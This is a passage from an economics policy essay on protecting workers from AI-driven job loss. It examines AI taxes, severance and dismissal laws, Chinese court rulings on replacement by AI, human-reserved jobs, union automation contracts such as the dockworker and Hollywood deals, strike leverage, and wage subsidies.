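Ordinary taxes mostly don't capture fees paid to foreign AI companies. Suppose a British law firm pays an American AI company £1 million a year. The fee lowers the firm's taxable profit in Britain, and the AI company records its own profit elsewhere. A British tax on robots or computing power would not cover servers abroad. In Wossnig's simulation, only a tax at the source of the revenue works. Britain could tax the AI company's British sales or require the law firm to withhold tax from the payment. At 10%, the government would collect £100,000 a year.

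Wossnig also finds that token taxes leave most of the fees untaxed, while Irwin and colleagues favor them partly because countries that import AI could collect the revenue. The disagreement may be mostly about how the tax is designed. Irwin and colleagues would charge it where the customer is, which makes it similar to a tax on British sales.

The size of the problem depends on whether AI companies keep earning large profits on their models. Wossnig assumes the fees stay at an eighth of output and calls this conservative, because AI's owners could raise prices as businesses come to depend on AI. If the fees grew to a quarter of output or more, foreigners could end up owning nearly all the capital. But competition could push prices toward the cost of running the models, leaving little profit to tax or send abroad. The rapid fall in prices is some evidence of this, at least for older levels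 of performance.

Countries that import AI also face pressure from the countries that export it. When European governments taxed the revenue of large internet companies, most of them American, the United States threatened tariffs. Irwin and colleagues think countries acting together could resist such pressure, as the European Union did when it passed its privacy and AI laws.

Taxing AI in the United States could push AI companies or their customers abroad. The Tax Foundation warns that Wyden's plan to end write-offs for data centers could drive investment overseas. Friedman argues that a tax on American AI providers would in effect subsidize foreign ones. The best answer is to tax sales to American customers wherever the AI runs, because data centers can move more easily than customers can. Officials would still struggle to collect from a foreign provider with no offices or assets in the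 United States.

### Governments that depend on AI companies

If a successful AI tax made a few AI companies the main taxpayers in place of workers, those companies would also gain the workers' leverage over the government. Suppose four companies each paid $250 billion a year. Any one of them could threaten to delay its next data center unless it got a lower rate or weaker safety rules. A nurse who pays $10,000 in income tax can't make a threat like that alone, but a government that relies on a hundred million people like her needs their cooperation.

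H.R. 10044 would create this dependence within a single program. All the revenue would go into a trust fund for the new jobs, so a law that restricted AI would also cut the money for childcare workers and home builders. People in those jobs, many of whom might have lost their previous jobs to AI, would have a reason to want AI sales to grow. Congress could avoid this by paying for the jobs out of general revenue, but then the program would compete with everything else in the budget.

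Taxing sales to a country's residents would make it harder for AI companies to threaten to leave. A company that moved its headquarters would still owe tax on its sales there, so it could avoid the tax only by giving up those sales. It might do that if the market were small. Leaving a large market would lose it a lot of money, but if hospitals, banks and government offices depended on its models, the government might give in first.

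## Laws that restrict dismissal or reserve work for people

A tax of a few percent on AI can lose its effect within days as AI gets cheaper. Severance pay keeps its effect longer because it depends on the worker's salary, not on the price of AI. Many countries also forbid dismissals without an accepted reason, and some laws reserve particular jobs for people even if a machine could do them.

### How severance changes the decision to automate

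Suppose an employee costs $60,000 a year and AI can do her job for $20,000, so replacing her saves $40,000 a year. If the law entitles her to a year's pay on dismissal, her employer recovers the $60,000 in 18 months. In general, this takes

*years* = *F* / (*w* − *c*)

where *F* is the cost of dismissing her, *w* what she costs per year and *c* what the AI costs per year.

| Yearly cost of the AI | Six months' severance | One year's severance | Two years' severance |
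|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 3 years | 6 years | 12 years |
| $20,000 | 9 months | 18 months | 3 years |
| Nothing | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |

Even if the AI were free, an employer would need a year to recover severance equal to a worker's annual pay. But an employer who expects to use the AI for five years will still save money by replacing the worker.

Severance raises the most a worker can demand before replacing her with AI becomes cheaper. Suppose the AI costs $20,000 a year and her employer would owe her $60,000 in severance. Spread over five years, the severance adds $12,000 a year to the cost of switching, so she could demand up to $32,000 a year, about half of what she costs now. Her employer would save as much by cutting her pay to $32,000 as by dismissing her, so a dismissal law protects her salary only if the employer can't cut her pay without her consent.

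Employers owe no severance for leaving a post unfilled. If a tenth of a company's employees leave each year and it replaces none of them, it will have 59% of its original workforce after five years and 35% after ten, without dismissing anyone.

Severance pay can even speed up the automation of vacant jobs. Suppose AI costs $70,000 a year today, but the employer expects it to cost $20,000 in three years. Without severance, it is cheaper to hire a person for $60,000 a year and replace her with AI later. If the employer must pay her a year's severance when it replaces her, she costs an average of $80,000 a year over the three years, so the employer uses AI from the start. It would still keep an employee who already had the same job.

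### Wrongful-dismissal rules in US states

Most US employers can dismiss people without giving a reason, a rule called employment at will. From the 1970s to the early 1990s, state courts created exceptions to it. Employers worried most about the "good faith" exception, which some courts at first seemed to read as a ban on dismissing anyone without good cause. Thirteen states introduced this exception.

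Autor, Kerr and Kugler, in *Does Employment Protection Reduce Productivity?*, compared manufacturing plants in these states with plants elsewhere, before and after the courts acted. In the states that adopted the exception, capital investment at plants rose by about 6.7%, and the number of new plants fell by about 7.4%, or roughly 9,000. Employers there also varied their staffing less from year to year, as one would expect if dismissing people had become more expensive.

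Autor and colleagues call these findings "suggestive but inconclusive". The states seem to have adopted the exception after a slump in investment, so some of the rise may have been a recovery. Employment at the plants also grew implausibly fast afterward, by more than 10% within six years in some estimates, which suggests that something besides the exception affected it.

Employers may also have been reacting to a legal risk that turned out to be smaller than they feared. Personnel and law journals exaggerated the risk of lawsuits, and in 1988 California's supreme court greatly narrowed the best-known ruling. The effects on staffing peaked about three years after adoption and then faded.

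Bena, Ortiz-Molina and Simintzi (2019), in *Shielding Firm Value*, used the same court decisions to study what companies invented. They separated patent claims for new production methods (process innovations) from all other claims, such as those for new products. After a state adopted the good faith exception, companies based there increased their process innovation by 6.1% to 8.9% relative to companies in other states. Other innovation hardly changed. The increase became clear after four years and was larger in industries where wages were a larger share of costs. The published version of the study puts the top of the range at 13.4%, according to UBC Sauder's *Employee protections can lead companies to innovate — and shed jobs* (2022).

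A new production method doesn't necessarily replace workers. One example from Bena and colleagues is a Ford patent for joining a steel rim to the aluminum or magnesium center of a wheel. The stronger evidence of replacement is that companies that had been good at innovating before the law changed then bought more equipment per worker and reduced employment, while the others made no significant change to either. Bena told UBC Sauder that over five or ten years a company can design a factory that makes the same product with half the workers.

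In the 1980s, a company needed inventors to escape the cost of dismissal rules. Employers can now rent AI that someone else has developed, so many more of them could escape that cost. But a dismissal law in one state or small country would probably do little to speed up AI development, because AI companies sell to the whole world.

### Robots and labor protection across countries

Workers' bargaining power can give companies a reason to automate. Suppose a carmaker spends $100 million on a production line that it could resell for only $20 million. Once it has bought the line, a long strike puts up to $80 million at risk, so workers can demand higher wages than they could when the company was still free not to invest. A company that expects this problem, which economists call holdup, may buy robots or spend less on equipment that needs people to run it.

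In *Institutions, Holdup and Automation* (2022), Presidente looked for this pattern in 35 OECD countries between 1993 and 2015. Industries with hard-to-resell equipment installed an extra 0.2 to 0.4 robots per thousand employees each year where workers had stronger constitutional rights, stronger representation or wider coverage by union agreements. Union membership made no clear difference. Presidente did not test dismissal laws and warned that the data can't establish cause and effect.

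*Robots and Labor Regulation* (Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto, 2022) examined dismissal laws and robot adoption in 19 countries between 2006 and 2016. Countries with strict laws adopted fewer robots overall. But strict laws were associated with relatively more robots in capital-intensive industries, where there is a bigger risk of holdup, meaning that workers demand a larger share of the returns after a firm has invested. Both patterns appeared only for laws that limit the acceptable reasons for dismissal, not for laws that just add procedures.

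Their explanation is that a robot is both an investment and a substitute for a worker. Strict dismissal laws make any investment riskier, because a company that expands and then loses customers can't easily cut its staff. But these laws also make it more attractive to use robots instead of workers.

A company that rents AI by the month and cancels when sales fall risks little money up front, unlike one that buys a robot. If Traverso and colleagues are right about why strict laws discouraged robots, the same laws would discourage AI less, but employers would still have an incentive to do without staff. An employer can hire people for a busy season without the large investment a machine requires, and people would lose that advantage too.

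### Who kept their jobs in German factories

Germany has strong job protection and many robots. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, used social security records to follow workers in 402 local labor markets from 1994 to 2014. They compared places whose industries adopted many robots with places whose industries adopted few. Each robot eliminated about 1.7 manufacturing jobs, but local services added about as many, mostly in services sold to other businesses.

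In a region with 100,000 manufacturing workers in 1994, one more robot per thousand workers led to about 470 fewer manufacturing jobs by 2014. Yet about 170 more people were still at their original plant than would have been without it. About 250 fewer had moved to another manufacturing plant, and about 250 fewer young people had started their careers in manufacturing.

Most of the workers that plants kept on because of the robots moved into new occupations, which tended to pay better and involve less routine work. Workers who had to leave their plant lost earnings and didn't easily recover. The young people who missed out on factory work mostly found jobs in services, and more of them went to university.

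Firing costs probably explain some of this. In regions with above-average union membership, robots increased the number of people who stayed at their original plants by about twice as much as in other regions. Dauth and colleagues use union membership as a rough measure of worker protection in general.

Young people did better in the heavily unionized regions, which suggests that protection did not simply move the losses from older workers to younger ones. The same increase in robots reduced young people's employment by about 130 jobs there, compared with 420 in regions with weaker unions, and the total loss of manufacturing jobs was about a third as large. The estimates are imprecise, though, and the two kinds of region may differ in other ways. Presidente finds the result hard to reconcile with the holdup theory and suspects that German labor relations are unusual.

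### Whether protection slows automation

Job protection probably slows the replacement of people who already have jobs. The German evidence and the steadier staffing levels in the American study both support this. Over a longer period, protection also gives employers a reason to redesign their work so that they need fewer people. The American patents are the best evidence for that, but they show only a modest increase, of 6% to 13%, in one kind of innovation. Manera and Uccioli, who study how job protection affects the adoption of technology, likewise find that developing new products pays off more when companies are free to adjust their workforce.

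So protection mostly delays job losses. The delay could help a 58-year-old bookkeeper, who may need only a few more years of work, and a government that needs time to prepare other policies, but it would do little for a 22-year-old looking for a first job.

Even present employees benefit only if their employers have other work for them. German plants could move a welder to quality control. If AI can also do that job, keeping her only costs the employer money, and the employer will look harder for a way around the law. Young people may also be unable to turn to service jobs this time, because AI can do much of the office work that robots couldn't.

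### Chinese rulings on workers replaced by AI

Chinese law lets an employer dismiss a worker with ordinary severance if a major change in circumstances has made the employment contract impossible to carry out. In two prominent cases, employers relied on this rule after replacing someone with AI, and both lost.

The first involved an employee named Liu, who had collected map data by hand since July 2009. In early 2024 the company decided to switch to automated collection using AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). It closed Liu's department and dismissed Liu later that year. *Beijing Labor Arbitration Case Declares AI-Driven Layoffs to Be Illegal* (Zhang, 2025) reported that a Beijing arbitration panel ruled the dismissal unlawful and that the city's labor bureau published the case on December 26, 2025. The panel reasoned that the company had adopted AI voluntarily to stay competitive,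 and that such a business decision did not count as a major change in the way a flood or a new regulation might.

The second worker, Zhou, checked AI-written sentences for a technology company in Hangzhou, according to Caixin Global (2026). Language models took over this work, though checking AI's output might be expected to survive automation. The company offered Zhou a lower position that would cut his pay from 25,000 yuan (about $3,655) a month to 15,000. When he refused, it dismissed him and offered 311,695 yuan in compensation, about a year's salary, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026).

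Zhou went to arbitration for more money and won. The company sued, lost, appealed and lost again. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court found that the company was neither downsizing nor in difficulty, and that AI had not made it "impossible to continue the employment contract". Fortune (2026) reports that the court also said companies can't unilaterally dismiss people or cut their pay because of technological progress. If the ruling covered only dismissal, employers could still use the threat of AI to push wages down.

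The rulings make replacing workers more expensive but don't forbid it. In China, an unlawfully dismissed worker can generally choose between getting the job back and twice the normal severance. In the earlier example, doubling a year's severance would lengthen the time needed to recover the cost from 18 months to three years. An employer can also negotiate a departure, offer a reasonable alternative job, or wait for people to leave and not replace them.

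Unlike American courts, Chinese courts don't have to follow earlier rulings, but the Hangzhou court designated Zhou's case as one that others can follow, according to The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026). That could make workers more willing to sue and employers more willing to settle. But the government is also urging industries to adopt AI widely, as OPB's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) points out. Chinese courts are not independent of the Communist Party, so if the leadership decides that the rulings hold back adoption, the courts can interpret "major change" more broadly.

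### Disclosing AI layoffs

US federal law doesn't require severance. Employers with at least 100 workers generally have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. An employer that doesn't can owe each worker up to 60 days' pay, about $10,000 for someone who earns $60,000. If replacing that worker with AI saves $40,000 a year, the employer recovers the $10,000 in three months.

Some American legislators want to know how many people AI is displacing before they decide how to respond. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled for the same reason. The number of unfilled vacancies would be especially useful because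 employers can avoid dismissal laws by not filling jobs, and layoff counts don't include those jobs.

Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers who announce mass layoffs whether AI or automation contributed. No employer said yes for at least the first several months. AI may have played little part in those layoffs, but companies also had a reason to avoid the bad publicity. Other companies might exaggerate AI's role to make ordinary cost-cutting look like progress to investors.

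Disclosure could help unions and voters see where jobs are disappearing while they still have the power to respond. It gives an individual worker no leverage, because it doesn't make anyone more expensive to replace.

### Jobs reserved for people

A government could also forbid employers to automate certain jobs. Bill Gates suggested this in August 2026, in the same essay where he called for taxes on AI. The National (2026) reports that he expects societies to "set aside certain things for only people to do" and calls this work "Human Reserved". He compares it to a nature reserve and thinks retraining displaced workers won't be enough, according to Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026).

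ThePrint's *Bill Gates wants job reservation for humans in the AI era* (2026) reports that Gates would reserve some jobs because replacing the people in them would cause severe economic disruption, and others because they have a human quality that technology shouldn't replace. His examples include childcare and jury service, according to The Next Web's *Bill Gates proposes ‘Human Reserved’ jobs and a tax on AI tokens*. The two reasons support reserving different jobs. Automating driving could be very disruptive because millions of people drive for a living, but few passengers would say that driving a bus depends on a human quality.

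Laws already reserve some work for people, usually for safety or quality. US airlines must have at least two pilots in the cockpit. California hospitals must have at least one nurse for every five patients on general wards. New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own gas since 1949, so every station needs an attendant. In August 2025, Illinois prohibited companies from offering therapy by AI, though people there can still discuss their problems with an ordinary chatbot.

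These laws have very different effects on pay. Reserving a job for people prevents an employer from replacing a worker with AI, but the employer can still hire someone else. Almost anyone can learn to pump gas, so New Jersey's attendants earn low wages even though the law has protected their jobs for more than 75 years. An airline can't quickly replace its pilots, who need years of training and a license, so they can bargain for high pay.

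It will be hard for reserved work to employ many people and also give them strong bargaining power. People whom AI displaces from other jobs will compete for the reserved ones, so wages will fall unless something limits the number of applicants. Strict licensing would keep pay and leverage high for those who got in, but it would exclude many people who needed the work.

Customers also limit what workers in reserved jobs can demand. If two-person crews made rail freight too expensive, shippers could switch to driverless trucks. Parents who can't afford a human nanny might look after their children themselves, with help from AI. Reserving work for people works best when the law also covers close substitutes or the government pays for the service.

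### Leverage over employers and dependence on legislators

Suppose a law requires a railroad to employ a person in a job that pays $60,000 a year and that AI could do for $20,000. While the law stands, she and her colleagues have leverage, because a strike would stop the trains and the company couldn't use AI to run them. But the law also costs the railroad $40,000 a year for each such worker. If it has 10,000 of them, repeal would save it $400 million a year, and more as AI gets cheaper. The company could spend a good part of that on lobbying for repeal.

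Laws that reserve work for people can change quickly. The US Federal Railroad Administration proposed a two-person crew minimum for most trains in 2016, withdrew the proposal under a new administration in 2019, and adopted a similar rule under the next one in 2024. In 2023, Oregon ended most of its ban on self-service gas after more than 70 years.

Governments can also weaken protection in ways that give current workers little reason to object. In 2015 Italy ended the right to reinstatement after most unfair dismissals, but only for people hired from that March onward. Employees hired earlier kept their rights, so the stronger protection disappears as they retire.

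Some of these laws still last. New Jersey's ban on self-service gas has survived repeated attempts at repeal, largely because many drivers like having someone else pump their gas. Workers in reserved jobs also vote, and they have a lot to lose. Laws that reserve childcare or nursing for people would probably have wide public support, because parents and patients would defend them too. But that support will protect workers only as long as governments have to listen to voters.

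Chinese workers have stronger legal protection against dismissal than most Americans do, but they can't form independent unions or vote out the government that grants the protection. Zhou could enforce that protection against his employer, but he would have little to bargain with if the state took it away.

Reserving jobs that use the state's power could give people more leverage over governments. Although a childcare strike can cause great inconvenience, jurors can stop a government from imprisoning its critics by refusing to convict. Police officers and soldiers have a similar power. A law that reserved these jobs for people would do little for wages, but it would preserve that power, provided that it took effect while the government still needed people to enforce its decisions and that the government couldn't easily repeal it.

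## Collective bargaining and worker voice over automation

Unions can negotiate limits on automation in their contracts without waiting for new laws. An employer that still needs its workers will make concessions to get their consent to new machines, because they can strike or refuse to work with the machines.

Suppose new cranes would save a port terminal $10 million a year, and its union could delay them for three years. The union's consent is then worth up to $30 million to the terminal. If the workers would lose $12 million in pay because of the cranes, any payment between $12 million and $30 million leaves both sides better off. The workers could take it as higher wages, guaranteed jobs or a fee on every container the cranes move.

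A union can trade its consent to a particular machine for concessions only once. After a port terminal starts running automated cranes, for example, it needs fewer workers, and those who remain have less leverage to defend the deal.

### The West Coast dockworkers' deal of 1960

In the 1950s, dockworkers on the US West Coast still moved much of the cargo by hand, and their union, the ILWU, had won many rules that kept crews large. Some rules limited how much a crane could lift at once. Others made dockworkers unload and restack goods that had arrived on pallets. Some crews worked "four-on four-off", with half the men resting while the other half worked.

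The union gave up most of these rules in the *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), which it signed with the Pacific Maritime Association, the association of West Coast employers. Employers no longer had to hire people they didn't need. They could use larger loads for new kinds of cargo, and the basic crew on a ship fell to about nine, plus up to four more when workers had to move cargo by hand. An employer introducing a new method had to discuss staffing with the union, but if they disagreed, the employer could use its own numbers until an arbitrator decided. The union kept a ban on "speed up", meaning a heavier workload for each person.

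In return, the employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. The fund guaranteed dockworkers a minimum number of paid hours a week if the new methods reduced their work, and it helped pay for early retirement. It did not cover work lost to a general fall in trade, and benefits would shrink if the money ran short. The union gave up part of its power to strike as well as its work rules, because the employers could hold back up to $13,650 a day, about one day's share of their yearly payment, if it stopped work in breach of the agreement.

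Container traffic on the West Coast then boomed as trade with Asia grew, according to Air Freight News (2023). As a result, employers never had to pay the guaranteed hours. But containers let far fewer people handle much more cargo, and the registered workforce shrank over the next two decades, largely because employers didn't replace everyone who retired.

The union itself stayed strong. In 1971 and 1972 it stopped work for 134 days, partly over who would pack containers, and won a better pay guarantee. Full-time registered dockworkers earned an average of $243,000 in 2024, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Contract Highlights*. That figure comes from the employers and excludes casual workers still waiting for registration, but it still shows how much leverage a small workforce can have when each member handles a large amount of trade.

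The ILWU made another deal over automation in 2008, agreeing to let employers automate whole terminals in return for better benefits, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract*. Under the current contract, both sides accept that robotic terminals will displace dockworkers. The number of jobs lost is disputed. ABI Research reports that a study for the union found a loss of nearly 5% at automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach, while a study for the employers found no loss. The employers also point out that paid hours grew more than twice as much at automated terminals as at others between 2015 and 2021, but the automated terminals may have taken cargo, and therefore work, from the others.

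### The East Coast limits on automation

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts have a different union, the ILA, which has resisted automation more. In October 2024 it held its first coastwide strike since 1977, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. After three days the employers offered to raise the top hourly wage from $39 to $63 over six years. The two sides took another three months to agree on automation.

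The resulting contract, the United States Maritime Alliance's *Master Contract*, bans fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning anything "devoid of human interaction". It also bans operating ship-to-shore cranes remotely. Terminals can still install partly automated cranes in the storage yard. At a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, one person could supervise several of these cranes by video. Each new crane must have an operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time.

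The union can delay an employer from introducing other new technology but cannot prevent it. The two sides have 120 days to agree on staffing locally. If they fail, a joint committee has another 30 days to settle the dispute, which must otherwise reach an arbitrator within 30 more. The arbitrator's decision binds both sides.

A terminal that breaks these rules pays a penalty of $10,000 a day. At the current top wage of $54 an hour, that equals the basic daily pay of about 23 workers, so a terminal that replaced more workers than that might prefer to pay the penalty. The stronger deterrent is that the union can withhold labor if the terminal refuses to acknowledge the violation.

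The East Coast union also gets a share of the savings. In 1960, shipping companies began paying a royalty of $1 a ton on containers that its members don't pack or unpack. They added a second dollar in 1971 and a third in 1977. Two of the three dollars go to workers as extra pay and the other goes to health care. Total royalties rise with cargo even if the number of workers falls, whereas the West Coast employers paid a fixed sum in 1960 and kept any further savings. But the rate has never kept up with inflation. A dollar in 1960 bought about as much as $11 does today.

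Fortune (2025) reports that port operators argue limits on automation leave US ports behind Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore. But ABI Research notes that some ports did not become more productive when they first automated, so accepting a ban costs employers less. If the machines improve, employers will have more reason to oppose the ban when the contract ends in September 2030.

### Hollywood writers and actors

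Before the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, the Writers Guild of America asked the studios to agree that only people would write scripts. The studios refused and offered annual meetings about technology, according to The National Law Review's *Automating Entertainment* (2023). The writers struck for 148 days and won much more than the studios had offered.

The Writers Guild of America's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the terms for studios' use of AI. AI can't count as a writer. A studio must disclose any AI-generated material it gives a writer, and it can't require a writer to use AI. It also can't give a writer an AI-generated screenplay and pay her only for a rewrite. Suppose a new screenplay pays $100,000 and a rewrite pays $40,000. The writer must get the full $100,000, so the studio can't save $60,000 on her fee by starting from an AI draft.

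This stops studios from paying writers less by treating them as editors, but it doesn't stop studios from hiring fewer writers. Other clauses in the contract do more to protect jobs by setting a minimum number of writers for some television shows.

The Writers Guild of America renewed its contract in April 2026 without a strike and gained little on AI. A studio must now notify the guild if it licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system, and must discuss "remuneration, if any" (Writers Guild of America, 2026). This covers only paid licenses to unaffiliated companies, so a studio that trained its own model on the scripts would not have to notify the guild.

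The guild had more urgent problems. A shrinking industry had cut jobs and strained its health fund, which relies on contributions tied to writers' earnings. The Writers Guild of America expects the new contract to bring the fund about $280 million in new money from the studios. Screen Daily reports that the studios had asked for a five-year contract and the guild accepted four years instead of the usual three. AI remains a source of conflict. In December 2024 the guild asked studio heads to stop AI companies from taking writers' work, and in September 2026 its magazine was still urging studio heads to "come off the sidelines" (Henerson, 2026).

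The actors' 2026 contract lets producers use an AI performer only if it brings "significant additional value" over a live actor, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Union leaders expect this to keep AI actors rare. Whether it does will depend on how arbitrators read the phrase, especially whether they count lower costs as value.

The writers', actors' and East Coast dockworkers' contracts all end in 2030. Their protections hold until then, even if AI improves quickly. The unions will then have to renew them, and a long strike will put little pressure on studios if AI can write scripts that audiences like.

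### Worker seats on German boards

Workers can also influence automation if they have a right to take part in company decisions. In Germany, workers in many companies elect some members of the supervisory board, which appoints the executives and oversees large investments. They can also elect a works council, which the employer must consult about matters such as staffing and working hours.

Until August 1994, nearly all German stock corporations had to give workers a third of the board seats. A reform that month abolished the requirement for new corporations with up to 500 employees but kept it for existing ones. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2020), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, compared companies that incorporated shortly before and shortly after the reform. They estimated that worker seats raised pay by 0.4% to 2.3%, too little to distinguish from zero, and their main comparison rules out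 a rise of more than 4%. Worker seats did not raise the labor share.

To test bargaining power more directly, Jäger and colleagues used a standard model of wages:

*w* = *b* + *φ* × *s*

Here *b* is what a worker could get elsewhere, *s* is the surplus per worker that the company and its workers divide, and *φ* is the workers' share of that surplus. If board seats increased *φ*, pay would rise more with productivity at companies with worker directors than at companies without them. But in both groups, a company that produced 10% more per worker paid only about 0.7% more.

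Jäger and colleagues found no sign that having worker directors leads companies to invest less, which critics had predicted would happen because of holdup. Companies with worker directors had over 50% more capital per worker, although the estimate is so imprecise that the true difference could be small.

Shareholders' directors can always outvote workers who hold a third of the board seats, which may explain why pay hardly changed. Jäger and colleagues cite an older study that found wages 6% higher after workers gained half the seats in coal and steel in 1951, but the study compared whole industries, so other changes could have contributed. Workers might have more control with half the seats, or with company shares of the kind Swedish unions sought through wage-earner funds. A worker director has a vote and better information, but neither makes the company lose anything if workers withdraw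 their labor.

### Consultation and new technology

Consultation doesn't seem to slow automation much. *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) found in survey data from more than 20,000 European workplaces that those with employee representatives were more likely to use robots and advanced digital tools such as big data analysis.

Modern companies might be more likely to have both worker representation and advanced technology, so Belloc and colleagues also looked at Italy, where workers in companies with more than 15 employees have the right to set up a representative body. Around that cutoff, representation raised the share of companies buying advanced digital tools by 6 percentage points. It had no clear effect on robots or employment, but it led companies to train people more and change their production methods more often. The results depend partly on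 the choice of statistical method. Belloc and colleagues also cite a German study in which works councils reduced the use of digital technology, except in plants where many jobs were physically demanding.

In the European survey, the link between worker representation and technology was strongest in countries where unions and employers set wages centrally. Workplace representatives there have less say over pay, so managers may find it easier to cooperate with them. Consultation can therefore help workers get training and pass unpleasant tasks to machines. But if AI can replace workers entirely, an employer can consult them and still replace them.

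### When an employer can work through a strike

Suppose a terminal takes in $1 million a day and pays $300,000 of it in wages. A strike that stops all work costs it $1 million in revenue but saves the wages, so it loses $700,000 a day. If managers and machines can keep part of the terminal running, the daily loss is

*loss* = (1 − *m*) × *R* − *W*

where *m* is the share of the work that continues, *R* the daily revenue and *W* the strikers' daily wages.

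| Work that continues | Daily loss if wages are $300,000 | Daily loss if wages are $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $700,000 | $900,000 |
| 50% | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| 70% | Nothing | $200,000 |
| 90% | Saves $200,000 | Nothing |

With the larger wage bill, the strike stops costing the terminal money once 70% of the work can continue. A union can therefore lose its leverage long before AI can do all the work. The calculation leaves out the cost of running the AI and the loss of any customers who leave for good.

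A smaller workforce has more leverage if the work still stops when it strikes, because the employer saves less in unpaid wages. This is how the West Coast union could lose members and stay powerful. But automation usually also increases the share of the work that can continue during a strike. In 1983 about 675,000 telephone workers in AT&T's Bell System struck for three weeks, and most customers could still make calls because the switching was automatic and managers filled in as operators. A backlog of repairs and installations built up, though, and the unions still won raises.

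Strikes may also encourage employers to automate. Labor Notes reports that port employers want automated equipment partly to reduce the effect of future strikes. Belloc and colleagues cite an early version of Presidente's study, which found that industries with more strikes later adopted more robots. But in Belloc and colleagues' own survey, past strikes did not explain why workplaces with worker representatives used more technology.

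### Rivals without unions and workers outside the deal

A union can't protect jobs for long if its employer loses customers to cheaper rivals. Suppose a unionized call center agrees to keep its human staff at $30 an hour while a rival uses AI at $10 an hour. The agreement will protect those jobs only until clients switch to the rival. Dockworkers' jobs are safer because shippers can't easily avoid a whole coast. But only about 6% of US private-sector workers belong to unions, and most work in industries where customers can switch more easily.

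As one defense, the East Coast contract requires anyone who buys a shipping company's wheeled frames, which trucks use to haul containers, to promise that union members will keep repairing them until 2030. Bargaining for a whole industry, as is common in Germany, goes further because it can bind most domestic competitors, though not foreign ones. It also doesn't correct the automation race in the layoff trap model, where companies ignore how their layoffs reduce sales at businesses elsewhere.

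Unions also bargain for their members, who may not be the people who lose most. The 1960 guarantee covered only the fully registered dockworkers of the time. It gave nothing to casual workers or to young people who might have been hired to replace retiring dockworkers. Containers also moved much of the packing to inland warehouses outside the union. The East Coast royalty compensates dockworkers for losing that work, but it would not help the warehouse workers if machines replaced them.

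AI could widen the gap in protection between unionized workers and freelancers. A writers' guild can protect a screenwriter, but a freelance translator usually has no union and no single employer to bargain with. Dismissal law doesn't help her either, because a client can stop sending work without dismissing her.

### Leverage of the people who build and run AI

If AI replaces most workers, the engineers and technicians that AI companies still need could have great leverage, and they might use it to help other workers. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the board reinstated him within days. But his return also served the employees' own interests, because many held a stake in the company and were about to be able to sell some of it. Demanding that OpenAI's customers keep their call-center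 staff would instead reduce the value of that stake.

Workers sometimes take risks for strangers. In 1984, dockworkers in San Francisco refused for 11 days to unload South African cargo to protest apartheid, and stopped only when a federal court intervened. US law restricts strikes aimed at other companies, and it may not protect employees who strike over how customers use their employer's product. AI companies could also try to replace striking engineers with their own models, so the engineers' leverage might not last much longer than other people's.

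A company can easily withdraw concessions its employees win, as Google did. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on a military AI project. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to develop AI for weapons, but dropped the pledge in 2025. AI staff who wanted to help displaced workers would do better to demand that the company pay in advance into a fund it doesn't control. The West Coast dockworkers got a fund with joint trustees, but the employers paid into it year by year and could withhold money if the union broke the agreement.

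## Wage subsidies and publicly funded jobs

Automation taxes, dismissal laws and union contracts are all meant to make it expensive to replace people. A government can instead make workers cheaper to keep by paying part of their wages, or it can employ people itself.

A government can add to the earnings of low-paid workers through the tax system, or cut the payroll tax that employers owe on certain employees. Short-time work schemes pay employees for hours their employer has temporarily cut. Wage insurance covers part of the lost pay when someone loses a job and takes a worse-paid one. A government can also create jobs, or even guarantee one to anyone who wants it.

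### Who gains from a subsidy

The person who receives a subsidy may not be the one who gains from it. Economists call the actual division of the gain the subsidy's incidence.

In a hypothetical town, 1,000 cleaners earn $12 an hour. For each extra dollar an hour that cleaners take home, 50 more people want the work. For each dollar an hour that employers save, they want to hire 100 more cleaners. If the government adds $3 to each hour's pay, more people want to clean, and competition among them pushes the wage employers pay down to $11. Cleaners then take home $14, $2 more than before, so 100 more people want the work. Employers pay $1 less, so they want to hire 100 more cleaners.

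So the cleaners gain $2 of the $3 and their employers gain $1. The split would be the same if the government paid the employers, because they would then compete for cleaners until the wage reached $14. In general,

*employers' share* = *S* / (*S* + *D*)

where *S* is the number of extra people who want the work for each extra dollar of pay, and *D* is the number of extra workers employers want for each dollar off the cost. Employers gain most when a subsidy draws many people into work but employers have little use for more of them. If a few cleaners don't qualify for the subsidy, they also earn $11, so it leaves them worse off.

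### Phelps's case for subsidizing low-wage work

The economist Edmund Phelps has argued for wage subsidies since 1994. His book *Rewarding Work* (2007) proposes paying companies for every low-wage worker they employ, with the largest payments for the lowest-paid jobs. A company might get $5 an hour toward a $10 job, $2 toward a $14 job and nothing toward an $18 job. Companies would hire more of these workers, and the competition for them would raise their pay.

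The case for wage subsidies is partly about bargaining power. In *How to end low-wage work forever* (2025), Glasner and Ozimek say the purpose is to reproduce the conditions of full employment, when decent jobs are abundant. A cleaner who can easily find another job has less reason to put up with a bad one. In *Poverty as Injustice* (2020), Phelps also argues that work matters for its own sake, because people need to support themselves to have self-esteem and most can find personal fulfillment only through work.

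Critics object that a wage subsidy helps people only if they take a low-wage job. *Problems with Wage Subsidies* (2024) argues that the subsidy, alongside the threat of destitution, pushes people into jobs, and that it misses single parents who are too busy with their children to work for pay. A basic income would let people turn down bad jobs.

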